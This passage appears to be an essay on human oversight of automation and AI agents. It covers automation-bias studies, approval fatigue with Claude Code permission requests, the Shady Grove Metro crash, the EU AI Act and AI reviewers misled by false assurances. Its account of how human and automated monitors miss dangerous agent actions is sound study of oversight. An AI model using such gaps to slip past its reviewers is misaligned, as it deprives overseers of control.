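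In a similar experiment, students saw the aid's verdict before giving their own answer. They were wrong 27% of the time when the aid was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right, so over-reliance was the larger problem. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments to this order. The comparison is loose, because one experiment measured a single choice about a reward and the other individual judgements. Still, asking people for their own answer first may make them less willing to accept good advice, and it did not protect the doctors studied by Schlicker and colleagues from bad advice.

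Professionals under-use AI too. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent, so they read too much into agreement between the two. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can overcome these errors, it is usually better to assign a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to have the radiologist decide with the AI's help.

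An expert's stated doubts about AI don't always lead to disuse. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out the fair mark, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and others that an AI had.

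When the mark of 5 was too low, the teachers' own marks were off by an average of 1.59 points if they thought an AI had given the 5, and 1.39 if they thought a colleague had. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the average error when they thought it came from a colleague. When the 5 was too high, who they thought had given it made no significant difference.

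So the teachers deferred more to the AI when it was too harsh, which is misuse. The experiment could not have revealed disuse, because the suggested mark was always wrong and teachers were right to overrule it. It is unclear why the teachers deferred more to the AI. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the AI's perceived ability, but the teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague. On average, they were also slightly unwilling to let AI grade students.

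### Permission requests from AI agents

Permission requests from an AI agent can work like an alarm with a very low threshold. For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked users by default before it ran a command or changed a file, and most of those actions were probably harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the resulting inattention "approval fatigue".

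Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the requests. That figure alone doesn't show that they have stopped reading, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if one command in 1,000 were dangerous.

A test with planted errors is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in which one approval request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits the cry-wolf effect. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the results in a post promoting an automated replacement for the requests. Still, about 62% of ordinary users had at some point bypassed the requests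 or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

When users routinely approve an agent's requests to run commands without reading them, they commit both disuse and misuse. Each request is a warning, so ignoring it is disuse, and letting the command run unexamined is misuse because it relies too heavily on the agent. Telling users to trust the agent less addresses only the misuse. Users will have little reason to read the requests until a larger share of those requests should be refused.

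In Anthropic's replacement, an automated classifier checks each action and blocks those that look risky. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the study, or 89%. The human testers caught only six of those it missed, so adding their review would have raised the total to 943. In its post on approval fatigue, Anthropic reports that the classifier wrongly blocked about 0.4% of harmless actions in real use. If both rates held and one command in 1,000 were dangerous, about 18% of the commands it blocked would be dangerous.

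Users do scrutinize some requests. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, although some of those rejections must reflect preference rather than danger. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. They will probably review those changes more carefully if they haven't just approved 50 harmless commands.

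## Checking for abuse: is the overseer's job one a person can do?

An operator who approves everything, or ignores every alarm, may be coping with a job that nobody could do well. Parasuraman and Riley trace such jobs to abuse, in which designers and managers automate what they can, for technical or economic reasons, and leave the rest to a person.

Designers often automate a task to get rid of human error, but they make errors too, and an operator may be unable to correct them. *Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse of Automation*, a set of reading notes on the 1997 paper, includes the paper's example of an aircraft sensor that detects weight on the wheels. Designers can use the sensor to lock controls that are safe only on the ground, such as reverse thrust. The lock prevents a mistake in the air, but if the sensor fails during a landing, the pilot can't use the engines to brake. Managers can also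 enforce a rule from a distance by letting the machine make a decision and forbidding the operator to take over.

The operator then mostly watches a machine that rarely fails, which encourages misuse. Abuse can also lead to disuse. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She connects this with the importance people attach to their skills.

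### The collision at Shady Grove

On the night of January 6, 1996, a Washington Metro train under automatic control failed to stop at Shady Grove station, near Gaithersburg, Maryland. It hit an empty train parked about 470 feet beyond the platform. The collision killed the operator but did not hurt the two passengers. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996) traces the crash to decisions managers had made over the previous two months.

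For most of the Metro's 20-year history, controllers had let operators drive by hand in bad weather. On November 17, 1995, the control centre's superintendent banned this except in an emergency. Many trains had just developed flat spots on their wheels, and some evidence suggested that manual driving was the cause. Managers imposed the ban before their engineers had tested that explanation, and without consulting the safety office. Three days later, they ended weekly manual practice and the rule that operators drive the first trip of the morning by hand.

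The Metro recorded 14 station overruns in the 17 days before the ban, nine on the first day after it, and 85 in December. Even the flat spots increased, from 82 in the six weeks before the ban to 92 in the six weeks after. The NTSB acknowledged that other factors may have contributed, but found no sign that managers had analysed either trend.

When trains began overrunning platforms in the snow on January 6, one controller asked several times to let operators drive by hand. He told investigators that the superintendent refused each time. The superintendent didn't recall the requests but said he would have refused them.

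The train that crashed had already overrun two stations. At the second, it stopped with one car beyond the platform, where it could not receive the reduced speed limit for the next stretch, so the system defaulted to 75 mph. The operator reported this and was told to stay in automatic. A minute later he reported that the train had reached 75 mph. The controller on the radio was worried, but said afterwards that he did not feel he had an emergency that would justify risking his job.

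Neither man knew that the train could not stop in time. The Metro's designers had spaced trains assuming each could slow by at least 1.65 mph per second, but the braking specification required only 0.88 mph per second on very slippery rails. The automatic system began braking 2,822 feet before the stopping point. In the NTSB's tests at 75 mph on wetted track, a similar train needed 3,353 to 4,588 feet to stop. This mismatch had probably existed for most of the Metro's history, but it had gone unnoticed because operators drove manually in bad weather.

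Misuse explains little of this accident. The operator noticed the excessive speed and reported it, and one controller tried to stop relying on the automation. The radio controller did trust the system to slow the train, but a ban discouraged him from acting on his doubts. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB named the management and board of directors. They had made automatic operation standard in all weather without understanding its limits, and had not let staff use their own judgement. They had also failed to enforce a rule against parking spare trains on the arrival track.

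The managers had some reason to trust the automation. People had caused most of the Metro's accidents, and its only earlier fatal accident involved a train under manual control. But people had done much of the driving in bad weather, so the automation's good record was weak evidence of how it would perform in snow.

The Metro's rules already required operators to stop the train if anyone, whatever their rank, gave them an unsafe instruction. Few people will use that power if they expect to be punished for it. In *Safety Review of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA) Metrorail Operations*, written for the Federal Transit Administration, Gilbert, Gilbert and colleagues (1997) found that managers had undermined the written rules by intimidating subordinates and discouraging initiative.

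### Skills that fade without practice

The operator who died had started driving trains on November 1, less than three weeks before regular manual practice ended. The NTSB warned that operators could not stay proficient without that practice, but the lack of it did not cause this crash, because the operator never took manual control.

Bainbridge explained the problem in 1983, mainly with examples from process plants. An experienced operator adjusts a process smoothly with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years only monitoring may perform like a beginner. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation.

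Operators also need time to understand the current situation. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly from automation cannot prepare this way. The first generation of operators who monitor automation may manage because they used to do the work by hand, but their successors will not have that experience.

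Bainbridge called it an "impossible task" for a person to monitor a computer that an organisation installed because its decisions are better than theirs. That person has no sound basis for judging which of its decisions to accept. This is less of a problem when answers are easier to check than to produce. A reviewer may be unable to find the shortest delivery route, for example, but can easily see that a proposed route leaves out a customer.

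Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice where that is impractical. The time and effort spent on practice bring the least visible benefit when the automation works well, because operators then seldom need the skills.

### Five questions about an oversight post

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second. An assessor should therefore examine the overseer's job as well as the interface. Evidence from accidents and experiments suggests five questions to ask.

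1. Does the overseer have evidence that doesn't come from the machine? An AI agent's summary of its work is not independent evidence of what it did. The files it changed, or a log that it can't edit, are better.
2. Is there enough time to examine that evidence before an action does harm? Compare the number of decisions in a shift with the time a proper check takes.
3. Can the overseer stop the system without asking permission? Find out what happened to the last person who did.
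4. Does the overseer regularly do the underlying task without the machine? Reviewing its output all day does not count as practice.
5. Does the overseer learn about the errors they missed? Without this feedback, someone who misses half of them may believe that they catch nearly all.

The last question often requires information from outside the organisation. For example, when an agency wrongly stops someone's benefits, that person will usually know about the mistake before the official who approved the decision. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight depends on the relationships that the professionals who use a system have with one another, with its developers and with the people their decisions affect.

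An example shows how to answer the second question. Suppose an AI agent takes 400 actions in an eight-hour day, and one employee must approve them all. That leaves 72 seconds per action, with no breaks. If a proper check takes five minutes, the employee can check only 96 actions, or 24%. If four of the 400 are harmful and the employee chooses which to check at random, they will find about one a day on average (4 × 0.24 = 0.96), and none on about one day in three.

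The employee could instead look at all 400 for 72 seconds each. Assuming a full check catches every harmful action, that would be better only if a quick look caught more than 24% of them. In Anthropic's test of approval requests, people refused only 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands. At that rate, the employee would catch about one harmful action every two days. Checking everything properly would take more than 33 hours of work a day, or five full-time people.

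An employee who approves each action is "in the loop". The organisation could put them "on the loop", where they monitor the agent and step in only for exceptions, or "over the loop", where they set its objectives and review overall results. Both save time, but an employee on the loop depends on something else to identify the exceptions. If an automated filter flagged 96 of the 400 actions, including three of the four harmful ones, the employee could find those three. The organisation would still have to sample the other 304 to learn what the filter misses.

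### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education and policing. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the companies that develop these systems, called providers, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

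These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 delayed them. The amending law was published on July 24, 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). According to Data Protection Report (2026), the high-risk duties now start on December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and on August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to set out how providers can comply.

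Article 14 deals most directly with the overseer's power to intervene. It requires a way to override the system, but a stop button would not have protected the Metro controller's job. Article 26, as adopted in 2024, requires deployers, the organisations using the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time per decision or requires practice without the system or feedback on missed errors. A deployer could therefore receive a well-designed system from its provider and still give its staff 72 seconds per decision.

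Awareness of automation bias alone is a weak safeguard, since teaching Skitka's students about it left their omission errors unchanged. For remote biometric identification, such as identifying someone from camera footage, the Act also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it. The law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. The requirement is sensible, but two people working from the same poor image can easily make the same mistake.

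Ben Green makes a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Many policies let governments use algorithms as long as a person oversees the final decision. If people can't do this as legislators expect, the policy reduces scrutiny of the algorithm without fixing its flaws. An agency can answer criticism of a flawed system by pointing to the official who signs off on its decisions, and that official may then take the blame for the system's errors.

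Green's argument is strong against using oversight to justify an otherwise unacceptable system, but weaker as a case for dropping the duty to provide oversight. Article 14 applies alongside the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, and specifically mentions the risks that remain after providers have met them. Without such a duty, a deployer could buy a system that nobody can interrupt. The better response to Green is to make deployers show, through tests with planted mistakes, that their overseers catch errors, and to reject human oversight as a safeguard where deployers don't show this.

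### Overseeing AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps with little direction. The overseer is often also the user, who wants the job finished and has to judge many plans and actions that the agent produces faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because the work erodes the attention and expertise it requires.

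Much of Mitchell and colleagues' evidence concerns people who use AI to write or program, and some of it consists of users' own accounts. It is better evidence that heavy use of AI can weaken skills than that overseeing agents does. They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat users' approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them. If tired users approve confidently worded plans that are easy to skim, training will produce more such plans, which encourage even less scrutiny. This is plausible, but they present it as a risk and do not demonstrate it in a working product.

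They suggest that developers could limit what an agent may do without approval, group related actions for review and require explicit verification before a consequential step. Deployers could schedule breaks, rotate staff and have them regularly work without AI. Deployers could also separate the overseer from anyone who benefits from approval, and stop rewarding people for how much output they approve.

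Mitchell and colleagues recommend that users record their own view before seeing the agent's, but this did not help doctors when Schlicker and colleagues tested them with a failing AI. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known errors to see whether overseers catch them. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Deployers can reduce that problem by telling overseers about each planted error soon afterwards, which also gives them feedback they otherwise lack. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge the danger that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance.

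They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. The difference matters most for irreversible actions. A team has more opportunity to learn from its mistakes when an agent drafts code that the team will test before using.

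### Giving the checking to another AI

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, and Anthropic's classifier caught far more of the planted commands than people did. But AI reviewers can rely too heavily on other tools. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested this with language models looking for security flaws in C and C++ code. The models received notes from a code-analysis program, and some of the notes were false. A false assurance reported a safety check that the code didn't contain, while a false alarm reported that an existing check was missing. The study covered 916 pairs of flawed and repaired functions and 11 model configurations.

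False assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and the models disputed them far more often than false assurances. An alarm apparently led the models to look for the supposedly missing check and find it, while an assurance gave them no reason to look.

Changing the instructions did not reliably help. One model's accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 points when it verified each note in a separate step and was then shown which notes had failed. A second model gained about half as much, and that gain was not statistically significant. Liu and Gao studied functions in isolation, so the size of the effect may differ in a full code review. Their results still give deployers a reason to have an AI reviewer examine an agent's changes before reading the agent's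 assurance that they are safe.

### Two challenges to the taxonomy

The four terms describe a relationship at one point in time. In 2008 John Lee argued that people and automation adapt to each other. The officers of the *Royal Majesty*, for example, had learned to take an alarm's silence as a sign that nothing was wrong. With AI the machine can change too, since developers retrain it on what users approve. If a deployer tests its overseers only once, the result may therefore no longer hold after the next model update. The labels are still useful, but an investigator should record when each one applied and ask what the people and the automation had learned from each other.

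Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, object to the field's habit of treating people as components of a system. Variation in how people work then looks like a fault, usually to be remedied with training, procedures, design and more automation. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that systems work only because people vary what they do to make up for gaps in the design. In one study they cite, anaesthetic teams had to set up a new monitoring display by hand before each operation to follow rapid changes in blood pressure.

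The Metro case supports their argument. Managers saw manual driving as a source of damaged wheels, but it also compensated for brakes that could not perform as the designers had assumed. An investigator who only compared operators' actions with the written procedure would miss this and might classify a useful workaround as disuse. Parasuraman and Riley's definition of abuse is compatible with this point, because it concerns automation's effects on human performance. But people's adjustments can be harmful, as when officers stop cross-checking their position. Hollnagel and Dekker acknowledge that organisations must keep variation within acceptable limits, so someone still has to judge whether a particular departure from procedure made the system safer.
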